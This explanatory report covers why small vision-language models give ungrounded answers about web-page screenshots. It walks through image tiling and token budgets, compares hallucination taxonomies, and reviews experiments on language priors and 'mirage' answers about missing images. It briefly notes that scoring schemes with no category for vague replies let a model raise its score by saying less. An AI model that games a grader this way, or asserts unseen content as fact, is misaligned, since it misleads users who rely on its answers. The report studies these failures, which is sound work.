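# Confident but Ungrounded Answers by Small Vision-Language Models About Web-Page Screenshots

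## How does a small vision-language model answer a question about a web page?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Small ones have about 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer, so many can run on a laptop or phone. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters count as mid-sized. People give these models a screenshot of a web page and ask who wrote the article, when it was published or how to contact the publisher. The model usually replies in fluent prose, but its answer sometimes includes information that the page does not show.

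An answer is grounded if what is visible in the screenshot supports every claim in it, and ungrounded otherwise. Much of the research literature calls ungrounded answers hallucinations.

### An example page

This example uses an invented news page, open in a browser window 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. The byline under the headline reads "Ana Ruiz". Further down, the article quotes "Ana Torres, transport chief". The page shows the date 14 October 2026, and the menu across the top reads News, Sport, Culture, Subscribe. The window shows no contact link.

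If someone asks who wrote the article, "Ana Ruiz" is a grounded answer. "Ana Torres" is ungrounded because, although her name is on the page, she is presented as an official, not as the author. "Ana Ruiz, the paper's transport correspondent" is also ungrounded, because the byline gives no job title and one unsupported claim makes the whole answer ungrounded. If someone asks how to contact the newspaper, "the page shows no contact link" is grounded, while "choose Contact in the menu" is ungrounded because it refers to a link the page doesn't show.

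An answer is grounded if it is supported by what a person could read in the screenshot. A model that correctly guesses the address of a newspaper's contact page has still given an ungrounded answer if the screenshot doesn't show that address. A byline that a person could read in the screenshot counts as visible even if the model works from a shrunken copy in which it is blurred. A grounded answer can still be useless. For example, "the article quotes Ana Torres" may be supported by the screenshot, but it doesn't answer a question about when the article came out.

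### Which models people run, and why

Several families of small models were in use in late 2026. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B*, which announced a model with 3.1 billion parameters in August 2026, lists the model's main rivals: Qwen3.5 (2.3 and 4.7 billion parameters), InternVL 3.5 (2.4 and 4.7 billion) and Google's Gemma 4 E2B (5.1 billion). Gemma 4 E4B, despite its name, has 8 billion parameters in total, which makes it a mid-sized model. Google released both Gemma models for phones in April, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*. On 27 October, Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) announced a family of models of around 2 billion parameters, including a vision model. The newest release, Tether AI Research's VisionPsy2, comes in versions of 490 and 850 million parameters and was covered in Local Model Watch's *VisionPsy2* (2026)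 on 3 December.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing a model of this size: cost, speed, privacy, or the lack of a reliable connection. Privacy matters more for screenshots than for most pictures, because a browser window may show someone's email or bank balance. *VisionPsy-Nano*, the announcement of an earlier Tether model with 460 million parameters, gives similar reasons, saying that the image stays on the device and the model works offline. Liquid AI reports that its 3.1-billion-parameter model stays within about 3 GB of memory on a computer and writes 20 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on a Galaxy S26 Ultra phone.

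A model no longer has to be small to run on a phone. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. The whole model takes up only 3.9 GB because it uses little more than one bit per parameter. The smallest vision-language models need far less memory. SmolVLM-256M uses 0.8 GB to process one image.

SmolVLM is no longer new, but its paper, *SmolVLM* (Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), describes each stage in enough detail to follow the example page through the model. The model comes in three sizes. The 256M and 500M versions share a 93-million-parameter image encoder, and their language models have 135 million and 360 million parameters respectively. The 2.2B version has a 400-million-parameter image encoder and a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

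### From pixels to visual tokens

The image encoder runs first. In the two smaller versions, it takes a 512-by-512-pixel image and divides it into a 32-by-32 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. For each of the 1,024 patches, it produces a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in relation to its surroundings.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens and represents each token as a vector. The encoder's output could in principle go straight into that sequence as 1,024 extra tokens, but the text model inside SmolVLM originally had a limit of about 2,000 tokens in total, so a single picture would have taken up about half of it. Marafioti and colleagues raised the limit to 16,000 for the largest version, but training the smaller language models became unreliable beyond 8,000.

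SmolVLM reduces the number of vectors with a method called pixel shuffle, which joins the vectors from a block of neighbouring patches end to end into one longer vector. With blocks of 4 by 4 patches, the number of vectors falls by a factor of 16, from 1,024 to 64. These longer vectors are the visual tokens, and each represents a square of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 pixels, a figure that *SmolDocling* (2025) also gives for this model.

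The shuffle itself discards no numbers. The projector, a small network, then compresses each long vector to the size the language model accepts, so a single token has to represent sixteen patches.

Larger models such as InternVL and Idefics3 use 2 by 2 blocks. Marafioti and colleagues found that small models did better with 4 by 4 blocks, because the shorter sequence is easier for them to process. But that result is an average over captioning and question-answering tests, and they warn that large blocks harm tasks that need precise location, such as reading text. Small models may therefore do poorly with 4 by 4 blocks on a page of small print, even if those blocks improve their average score.

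Most current designs keep this order of encoder, compression and language model but vary the compression step. *RVLM* (2026) lists averaging over neighbouring patches, convolution and attention over local patches as alternatives to pixel shuffle. The 2.4-billion-parameter model in *JINA-VLM* (Koukounas, Mastrapas and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to pool the patches. Some newer models, such as the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, have no separate encoder.

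### How much of the text survives

The example page is 1,920 pixels wide, and the encoder's square is 512. Shrinking the page in proportion makes it fit with little computation, but reduces its width and height to 512/1,920, or about 27%, of the original. Body text on the web is commonly 16 pixels high, so it shrinks to a little over 4 pixels. A small letter such as the "u" in "Ruiz" is then about 2 pixels high, and the whole surname is a smudge about 9 pixels wide.

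The model then compresses the blurred, shrunken image into visual tokens. Each token covers 64 by 64 pixels of that image, or 240 by 240 pixels of the original page. At roughly 8 pixels per character and 24 per line, that is ten lines of 30 characters, so a single token can cover the byline, the date and the opening of the article.

Cutting the page into tiles avoids most of this loss. SmolVLM splits a large image into square tiles, encodes each one separately, and adds a downsized copy of the whole image to preserve the overall layout. By default, according to Hugging Face's *SmolVLM* documentation, the software resizes the image until its longest edge is 4 × 512 = 2,048 pixels and then cuts it into 512-pixel tiles. The example page becomes 2,048 by 1,152 pixels, which requires four columns and, since 1,152 is more than twice 512, three rows. The 12 tiles and the copy make 13 images, which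 at 64 tokens each produce 832 visual tokens. The text is now about 17 pixels high, slightly larger than on screen.

The 2.2B version uses different values. Marafioti and colleagues resized its images to a longest edge of 1,536 pixels, and *SmolVLM2-2.2B*, the page for a converted copy of its successor, lists a tile size of 384 by 384 pixels and 81 tokens per tile. Qwen3.5 uses one token for every 32 by 32 pixels of the image, according to Alonso and Lapata (2026) in *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, and does not use tiles. The arithmetic for the example page is as follows.

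| Model and setting | Height of 16-pixel text | Visual tokens | Width of page per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M, one tile | 4 pixels | 64 | 240 pixels |
| SmolVLM-256M, twelve tiles and a copy | 17 pixels | 832 | 60 pixels |
| SmolVLM-2.2B, twelve tiles and a copy | 13 pixels | 1,053 | 53 pixels |
| Qwen3.5, no tiles | 16 pixels | 2,040 | 32 pixels |

Gemma 4 instead gives every image the same number of tokens, whatever its size. The developer sets that number, from 64 to 1,089. At 1,089 tokens, each token covers an area of the example page equal to a square about 44 pixels wide, and at 256 tokens the square is 90 pixels wide.

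Tiling also creates problems. The number of tokens grows with the area of the image, so doubling both width and height quadruples it; *ERASE* (2026) puts a 4K image at around 16,000 tokens in recent models. A tile edge can cut through a word. The input to the language model must also indicate where each tile belongs. Marafioti and colleagues first wrote each tile's row and column as ordinary text, but their small models stopped improving at reading text. Using special position tokens, which the model learned during training, fixed this.

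Whether an installation splits images into tiles depends on who set it up. *SmolVLM2-256M*, the page for a third-party conversion of the model for use on devices, recommends turning splitting off. The default turns even a 512-by-512-pixel photograph into 17 pictures and 1,088 tokens, and this conversion has room for only 512 tokens in total. Turning splitting off loses no detail in a small photograph, since enlarging it adds none, but it shrinks the text on the example page to 4 pixels. As a result, nominally the same model can receive a legible byline from the same screenshot only if the installation uses tiles.

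Alonso and Lapata measured how many visual tokens models need to read text, though with mid-sized and larger models and with tables from financial documents. They asked models to transcribe pictures of tables at budgets from 64 to about 1,000 visual tokens per table. Transcript quality changed little down to 256 tokens and dropped sharply below that. Even at 64 tokens, the models could still tell which tables were relevant to a question. If small models behave the same way on web pages, which the study did not test, a model given the example page in one tile could still find the byline but be unable to read the name in it reliably.

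### Writing the answer

The language model receives one long sequence made up of the visual tokens, any standing instructions and the question. From this it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. In the notation that Ferdous uses, the probability of the token at step t is

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the input, image and question together, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens that the model has already written. In the simplest procedure, greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable token every time.

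Suppose the model is asked who wrote the example page and has so far written "The author is Ana". Either "Ruiz" or "Torres" could plausibly come next. If the visual tokens encode the byline clearly, "Ruiz" should get most of the probability. Otherwise, the choice depends more on the words so far and on patterns in the training text. The model will produce a surname in the same tone whether or not the byline is clear. That surname then becomes part of the input for the next step, and the rest of the sentence builds on it.

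The basic procedure has no separate step for checking the finished answer against the screenshot or for declining to answer. To say that the page shows no contact link, the model has to generate those words one token at a time, selecting each token over those of an ordinary helpful reply. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to reconsider. Liquid AI left this out of LFM2.5-VL-3B to keep the delay short.

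### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot holds only part of a web page, so sharper pictures would not solve everything. In the page's code, a link includes both the words shown on screen and the address that the browser opens on a click. The browser normally displays only the words. The "Subscribe" link on the example page could lead to a price list, a login form or another company's website, and a sharper screenshot would not show which.

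The screenshot also leaves out menus that open on a click, labels that appear when the mouse rests on an icon, and everything below the bottom edge of the window, including the footer, where many sites put their contact link. A model answering a question about the example page can therefore say that the screenshot shows no contact link, but it has no grounds to say that the newspaper has no contact page.

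A full-page screenshot includes the footer, but resizing it makes the text harder to read. If the page is 9,600 pixels long, SmolVLM's software reduces the longest edge to 2,048 pixels, shrinking everything to about 21% of its original size. Text that was 16 pixels high becomes 3.4 pixels high, smaller than when the visible window went into a single tile. Capturing both the footer and legible text requires taking several screenshots or raising the size limit and using more tokens.

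A model can also get information missing from a screenshot by clicking. In one Liquid AI demonstration, LFM2.5-VL-3B looks for a particular documentation page on a website by choosing where to click, receiving a screenshot of the next screen, and repeating this until it reaches the page. A model that has to answer from a single screenshot can only guess where a link leads unless the page states the destination.

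## What kinds of unsupported answer does it give?

A model that answers from a screenshot of a web page can go wrong in three main ways. The answers below are invented examples, not real model output. They all concern the example page, which has a byline for Ana Ruiz and quotes an official named Ana Torres.

An invented navigation target is a link, button, menu item or destination that the answer names but the page doesn't show. For example, a model asked how to contact the newspaper might reply "Click Contact us in the top menu" when the menu has no such item. The user at least discovers the error quickly, when they can't find the item to click.

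When asked who wrote the article, the model might reply "Ana Torres wrote it" even though the page names Ana Torres in a different role. A misattributed name like this is probably harder to catch, because a user who glances back at the page will find the name there.

If a user asks when the article came out, the model might reply "It appears to be recent, but the date is unclear". This is a hedged non-answer, a vague reply that doesn't give the information asked for. Strictly speaking, it is also ungrounded, because a person can read the date in the screenshot, so "the date is unclear" is false. The shorter reply "It appears to be recent" would not be false, but it would still be a hedged non-answer because it doesn't give the date.

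Unlike a hedged non-answer, an abstention is a reply in which the model states outright that the image doesn't contain the answer. An abstention can be correct, as with "The page shows no contact link" when there is none, or wrong, as with "The page gives no date" when the page does show one.

### Published classifications

The classification closest to web pages comes from Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*. They studied agents, which are models that operate an interface by clicking and typing. They collected failures by three mid-sized agents, each with about 7 billion parameters, on two datasets of phone screens, and grouped similar cases into eight subtypes, four about perception and four about reasoning. The examples in the last column are invented.

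| Subtype | What the agent gets wrong | On the example page |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: screenshot state | The state of the screen as a whole | Reports that the page is still loading |
| Perception: element existence | Whether an element is there | Sees "Contact us" in the menu |
| Perception: element attribute | An element's look, function or way of responding | Takes "Culture" for a search button |
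| Perception: element relation | How elements relate in position or meaning | Places "Subscribe" to the left of "News" |
| Reasoning: instruction | An explicit instruction for the current step | Told to open Sport, opens News |
| Reasoning: context | Consistency with the history, the permitted actions or its own reasoning | Notes that the byline reads Ana Ruiz, then answers Ana Torres |
| Reasoning: logic | The steps of the argument | Reasons that the article quotes Ana Torres, so she wrote it |
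| Reasoning: fact | Knowledge from outside the screen | Makes up the newspaper's telephone number |

A ninth label, "no fatal hallucination", covers correct actions, valid actions that differ from the answer key, and errors too small to affect the decision.

"Click Contact us" clearly belongs under element existence, but "Ana Torres wrote it" could belong under relation, context or logic, depending on how the model arrived at the name. Jin and colleagues allow up to three labels per case and decide such cases by reading the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. This doesn't work well for a model such as LFM2.5-VL-3B, which gives the wrong name without writing out its reasoning.

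*Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (2025) proposes another, narrower scheme for interfaces. It sorts replies about an icon's position into correct ones and three kinds of hallucination: biased, misleading and confusion. It has no category for a claim about who wrote an article.

SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition in detecting hallucinations, labels the wrong words and leaves the cause aside. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, list five categories:

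- invention: something that is not in the image
- mischaracterization: something that is in the image but wrongly described
- OCR problem: misread text (OCR stands for optical character recognition)
- miscounting
- other

The categories and data come from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), in which people annotated models' answers about photographs. Four of the five models had 8 billion parameters and the other had 27 billion, so none was small.

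Under this scheme, "Contact us" is an invention, "Ana Torres wrote it" is a mischaracterization, and "Anna Ruis wrote it" would be an OCR problem. Annotators mark only the characters that someone would have to change or delete to correct the answer. In "Ana Torres wrote it", they mark only "Torres", because Torres and the actual author share a first name.

The categories overlap. If a model says "Click Sign up in the menu", it may have invented a link or misnamed the Subscribe link. Mickus and colleagues found that confusion between invention and mischaracterization was one of the main sources of disagreement over labels. Annotators also disagreed about whether an answer contained any hallucination. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 for answers that people had written to contain an error. A small difference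 in how often two models invent things may therefore be due as much to the annotators' judgments as to the models.

### What can an answer say about a link?

A screenshot doesn't show the address behind a link, so any answer about where the link leads goes somewhat beyond what is visible. Judging such an answer requires deciding how far it can go before it counts as invented.

Jin and colleagues offer a way to separate avoidable errors from missing information. They compare what the agent did with the best that anyone could have done with the same information. An action a is a hallucination if both of these conditions hold:

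π(a | s) > π(a* | s)

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

Here, s is the information the agent has: the task, the current screenshot and the history. π(a | s) is the probability the agent gives to action a, Q is how well that action can be expected to turn out, a* is the best action available to someone who knows only s, and δ is a tolerance for small differences. The agent hallucinates if it prefers an action that is clearly worse than a*. Nobody can compute a* exactly, so the choices of human experts who see only s stand in for it.

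Under the definition, an agent isn't at fault for lacking the page's code. Suppose two newspapers have pages that look identical, but "Subscribe" opens a price list on one and a login form on the other. If the definition is extended from actions to answers, the best reply to "Where does Subscribe lead?" on both pages is that the screenshot doesn't show the destination. A model that answers "a price list" instead makes the same avoidable error on both pages, even though it is right on one. This assumes that a wrong guess is noticeably worse for the user than an admission of ignorance. If a wrong guess does almost no harm, it may fall within the tolerance.

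A link's label still supports some inferences. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to count an answer as wrong if it is inaccurate "or more specific than it should be". Under this rule, calling a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination, but "a street in Paris" is a fair inference if the Eiffel Tower is behind the street. Annotators should also mark "teacher" in "The man is a teacher" unless the picture makes this very clear, for example by showing him in front of a class.

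By the same rule, "Subscribe is for signing up to something the newspaper offers" is fair, because that is what the word means. "Subscribe opens a page with subscription prices" is a reasonable guess, but it is too specific for the screenshot to support, since the link might lead to a free newsletter. "Subscribe offers three months for one euro" is invented. A model could also stay within the evidence by advising the user to scroll down and check for a contact link, as long as it doesn't say that there is one.

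The two approaches differ on small additions. "Ana Ruiz, the paper's transport correspondent" gives the right author and an unsupported job title. An annotator following Mickus and colleagues would mark the job title. Jin and colleagues would probably accept the answer if the task needed only the name, because they overlook slips that don't affect the decision. The stricter rule is better for someone who intends to quote the answer.

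An answer can disagree with the answer key and still be grounded. Jin and colleagues found that automatic matching marked many sound actions as errors, such as pressing the phone's back button instead of the back arrow on the screen, or clicking the icon beside a label instead of the label. If a page had a second Subscribe button beside the article, an answer pointing to it would be as grounded as one pointing to the menu.

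### How do annotators treat "it seems" and "possibly"?

Mickus and colleagues regard expressions of uncertainty as desirable and tell annotators to judge the claim itself and leave the hedge unmarked. If a page names Ana Ruiz as the author and the answer is "The author is possibly Ana Torres", annotators would mark only "Torres". They would mark nothing in "The author seems to be Ana Ruiz", although the hedge is unnecessary.

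A sample that Vázquez and colleagues reproduce from the competition data illustrates the rule. Asked what a blue banner in a photograph was about, a model replied that it appeared to be a demonstration or protest sign, and that a precise translation was difficult without knowing the context. None of the three annotators marked any of this, although it doesn't answer the question. They marked text only once the reply became specific, starting with a claim that the writing included mathematical symbols, which two of them marked. Later the model described a smiley face as "potentially symbolizing positive values or demands". All three marked "positive", two marked the rest of the claim, and nobody marked "potentially".

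A false claim is marked even when it is hedged, but a hedged reply that makes no false claim is not marked. Mickus and colleagues deliberately judge whether what an answer says is true, not whether it says enough. An answer like "It appears to be recent" therefore passes, and a model that gave only such answers would have a perfect record.

Jin and colleagues come slightly closer to covering vagueness. They count failure to recognise an element that is on the screen as an attribute error, which could include an answer like "the date is unclear". But they designed their scheme for agents that have to choose an action, and it has no label for vagueness itself.

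*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compares a small model, SmolVLM2-500M, with the mid-sized Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photographs. Erol sorts wrong answers into five categories: object blindness (missing something prominent), semantic drift (recognising an object but describing it wrongly), prior bias (saying what is typical of such scenes whatever the image shows), spatial errors, and everything else. None of these categories depends on whether the model was confident or vague, so a wrong answer can get the same label either way.

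Erol also provides a simple word-matching classifier as a fallback, but it would classify the same kind of mistake differently depending on the names involved. "Ana Torres" shares a word with the correct answer, "Ana Ruiz", so it would count as semantic drift. If the official were called Maria Torres, the wrong answer would share no word with the correct one and would count as object blindness.

Schemes that compare each reply with a known correct answer do better on hedging. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026), which mainly tests the mid-sized Qwen3-VL-8B on multi-page documents, has eleven error categories, and three of them cover replies that don't commit to an answer:

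- "Insufficient evidence" is for replies that decline because the evidence doesn't support an answer.
- "No answer reached" is for replies that reason and then trail off.
- "Equivocal" is for replies that mention the correct answer without committing to it, such as "14 October may be the publication date, or the date of the council meeting".

A reply that notes a limitation and then answers anyway counts as the answer it gives. Even with this rule, no category clearly fits a reply of only "It appears to be recent". The reply is neither a refusal nor unfinished, and it doesn't mention the correct date, so it would probably count as "other".

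*TRAPSBench* (2026), a test that uses videos of physical events, separates answers from abstentions differently. Its instructions to the judge model, which grades the answers, also count a hedged but committed reply as an answer, but they count an evasive non-answer as an abstention. Applied to web pages, these instructions would give an evasive reply about a plainly visible date the same label as an honest statement that the page shows no contact link.

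Applied to the constructed answers, the definitions give roughly the following labels.

| Constructed answer | Jin and colleagues | Vázquez and colleagues | Erol | *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Click Contact us in the top menu" | Element existence | Invention | Prior bias | Answered an unanswerable question |
| "Ana Torres wrote it" | Relation, context or logic | Mischaracterization | Semantic drift | Wrong entity |
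| "It appears to be recent, but the date is unclear" | Perhaps element attribute | Probably none | No category for hedging | Insufficient evidence |
| "It appears to be recent" | None | None | No category for hedging | Probably other |

Anyone comparing two models needs to know which of these schemes produced their scores. If a scheme has no category for vague replies, a model can improve its score by saying less.

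### Recorded examples

Few published examples show small models giving free-form answers about web pages. The closest ones involve phone screens, other kinds of images, or larger models.

Jin and colleagues recorded the clearest example of an invented navigation target, from a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the task was to return to the previous screen on a phone, the model described a back arrow in the bottom left corner and tried to click it, but that part of the screen was empty. The correct action was the phone's own back command.

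In another of their phone-screen cases, an agent needed to paste a web address that it had copied earlier. The address was missing from the summary of its past actions, so the agent made one up from text on the screen. Jin and colleagues classify this under fact, because the agent didn't detect that it lacked the information. The error also resembles two of the failures on the example page, because the agent used visible text in the wrong role, as with a misattributed name, and produced a destination that the page didn't show.

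Models make an error similar to the misattributed name when identifying fonts. *Texture or Semantics?* (2025) asked models to identify the font in an image. In the harder version, the text in the image could be the name of a different font, so a model shown the word "Georgia" in another font might answer "Georgia". Pooled across models, this mistake made up 70% of all wrong answers in the harder version. It never occurred in the easier version, where the images contained ordinary sentences. The study also has a category for indecisive answers, in which the model lists several fonts without choosing one.

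*VisionTrap* (2025) records a small model giving non-answers, though not about web pages. It gave PaliGemma, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters, 500 unanswerable questions about surreal images. The model replied to most of them, "Sorry, as a base VLM I am not trained to answer this question." This reply is about the model's training, not the image, so it doesn't show that the model noticed anything missing from the picture. A grader could still easily count it as a correct abstention, since the questions had no answer.

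## Why does it state what the page does not show?

A model that names Ana Torres as the author of the example page could have reached that answer in four ways:

- The byline was too blurred by the time it reached the language model.
- The language model produced a likely name without making much use of the image.
- It read both names correctly but gave the wrong one the role of author.
- It had little basis for any name but gave one anyway, because its training rewarded answers more than admissions of ignorance.

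Several of these causes can contribute to the same answer. A blurred byline makes guessing more likely, and training affects whether the model states its guess as fact. Few of the experiments use small models, and none of those described below uses web pages.

### The detail never reaches the language model

Shrinking the example page to a single tile makes the byline illegible, and Alonso and Lapata found that models transcribed financial tables worse when they had too few visual tokens. But a model that can't read a name could still decline to give one, so poor transcription alone doesn't explain invented answers.

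Another approach is to test reading and answering separately. In *DISCO*, Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues (2026) asked models to transcribe scanned forms and letters, then checked whether each transcript contained the answer to a question about the document. The models also answered the question from the transcript alone and, separately, from the image. A reply counted as correct if it contained the right answer.

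GPT-5-nano answered 88% of the questions correctly directly from the image but only 43% from its own transcripts, which contained the answer 45% of the time. The text had evidently reached the model, but the model left much of it out when transcribing. The gap was small for the larger GPT-5-mini. Its transcripts contained the answer 87% of the time, and it got 91% of the questions right from the image.

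A good transcript followed by a wrong answer is more informative than a poor transcript, which doesn't prove that a detail was illegible. If a model copies the byline as "Ana Ruiz" and then names Torres as the author, blur didn't cause the error.

Benkirane and colleagues used only closed models, whose sizes are undisclosed, and kept the image resolution fixed. A more direct test would ask a small model the same question about screenshots of the same web page at several resolutions. If the model named the wrong author less often as the byline became legible, that would be good evidence that blur caused the errors.

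### The language prior fills the gap

A language prior is what a model expects from its training text before it takes the image into account. Most news sites have a contact link, so "Click Contact us" is a likely reply to a question about contacting a newspaper, even if the model sees no page. The simplest way to measure the prior is to ask the question without the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would describe images they had not received. They call a confident description of such an image a "mirage". They sent the models 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including "What is the license plate number shown?", with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged the replies, counting a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned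 the missing image nor showed any sign of uncertainty.

On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Some of the invented details were very specific, such as a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, from Gemini-3-Pro. When asked what language a newspaper was in, the same model answered Spanish and cited mastheads as proof, but on a lower reasoning setting it answered Chinese.

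#### Scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images or video frames. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average.

That ratio overstates the prior's strength on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing gets some of them right. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, a ratio of 71%. Random guessing would score 20%, which is already 33% of the score with images.

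Small language models can also learn to exploit the wording of questions. The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model had practised on similar questions, the result is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about how an ordinary small model would answer without a screenshot.

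Every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image was removed, and accuracy with images was compared on the full and reduced benchmarks. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects, and MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
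| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. The researchers removed 77% of the questions from MicroVQA. Luck accounts for some of the removals. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on about 49% of five-option questions. The method removes easy questions as well as guessable ones, so some fall in accuracy was to be expected.

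GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. It had answered all the remaining questions wrong without the images, so it may often have repeated the same wrong answer when shown them. But with only 240 questions, a gap this small could be due to chance.

#### Telling the model to guess

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in five, and did not change in two.

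They infer that a model answering as if there is an image uses cues in the question that it doesn't use when answering as if it is guessing. However, the evidence comes from only one model and one wording. The notice also asked the model to give its reasons, which may have affected the score.

#### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports a similar test on CharXiv, a benchmark about charts. With all the images removed, the earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

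GPT-5 was also one of the models in the mirage experiment, so the 9% depends on the test. The two tests used different questions and grading, and OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with reasoning on, whereas Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT models with reasoning off.

All these vision results come from frontier models. A small model has probably learned less that it could use to guess, but it may also have had less training in noticing that an image is missing, so neither 60% nor 9% is a safe estimate for it.

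#### When the image is there

Removing the image doesn't show how much a model relies on its prior when the image is present. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this reliance inside a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, and a much larger one, Qwen3-VL-32B, using radiology images and illustrated exam questions.

They asked the model each question and four paraphrases of it, with and without the image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". When the model had no image and said it couldn't answer, they labelled its reply with the image "non-mirage-like". They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the image and text.

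For Ovis2.5-2B on radiology questions, the classifier was right 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the wording of the replies was right 62% of the time. On medical exam questions, the two scored 68% and 67%. Another classifier reached 97% on radiology by comparing activations with and without the image, but its labels came from a similar comparison of the replies, so the high score is less surprising.

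Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage. The model may ignore the image and answer from the question's wording, or it may internally construct visual content that isn't there and answer from that. If asked for a contact link, a model with the first kind of mirage would give the usual advice, and a model with the second would in effect picture a menu with a Contact item, but both could write the same reply.

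To separate the two, they measured how much the question alone helps the model towards the correct answer:

PHI(Q) = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q₀)

Here a* is the correct answer, Q is the question, and Q₀ is the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on the radiology questions, so the radiology questions made the correct answer less likely on average. The researchers take this as a sign that those mirages came from imagined images. But a model can also guess badly from text, so a low value doesn't establish that it imagined anything. They call the distinction between the two kinds a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational.

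#### Correcting what is on the page

The prior can also override text that is on the page. Lee, Mohta and colleagues, in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered words in 1,706 documents, rendered the documents as page images and had models transcribe them. They scrambled the inner letters of some words, swapped letters for similar-looking ones in others, and replaced others with random letters. If a model transcribes "prbolem" as "problem", it has used the word its prior favors instead of the one on the page.

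The table shows the fall in word-level accuracy (F1, in percentage points) on scientific papers. Qwen3-VL-4B is a small model, Qwen3-VL-235B is a much larger one from the same family, and Tesseract is a conventional text-recognition program.

| Model | Similar-looking letters | Scrambled letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.2 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
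| Tesseract | 0.2 | none | 0.8 |

When Qwen3-VL-4B misread a word altered with similar-looking letters, it wrote the original word 64% of the time. The larger model did so 80% of the time. With random letters, both did so less than 1% of the time, because nothing in the image suggested the original word.

The random letters help separate reading errors from the effect of the prior. The large model copied them fairly well, so its errors on the other words probably came mostly from a prior that favors real words. The small model lost almost 10 points even on random letters, so it seems to have had trouble reading as well.

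Lee and colleagues' result suggests that a small model might change an unusual surname in a byline to a common one, though they didn't look at names in particular. The user would have no reason to suspect the error.

### Does the image or the model's own text drive the answer?

Once a model has written "The author is Ana", those words may influence the surname it writes next more than the screenshot does. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Prelim Attention Score to try to detect this. "Prelim" means the text that the model has already written.

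They started with a more direct measure, which compares the model's predictions for the next word with and without information from the image:

I(v; Yₖ | y₍<ₖ₎, t) = H(Yₖ | y₍<ₖ₎, t) − H(Yₖ | y₍<ₖ₎, v, t)

In this formula, v is the image, t is the user's request, y₍<ₖ₎ is the text so far and Yₖ is the next token. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. An image that barely reduces the uncertainty contributes little to the next token. To estimate the prediction without the image, the researchers averaged the model's predictions over many other images, which takes too much computation for everyday use.

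The Prelim Attention Score is a cheaper substitute. When a model produces a token, it assigns attention weights to all the earlier tokens, and these add up to 1. The score for token k is the share that falls on the model's own earlier output:

s(k) = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(k, j)

This time H is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that each assign their own weights. Aₕ(k, j) is the weight that head h gives to token j, where j runs over the tokens the model has already written. A higher score means the model relies more on its own text.

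Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested the score on photo descriptions written by three mid-sized models, each with 7 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.85, meaning that an invented object scored higher than a real one 85% of the time. A score based on the probability of the word itself reached 0.62.

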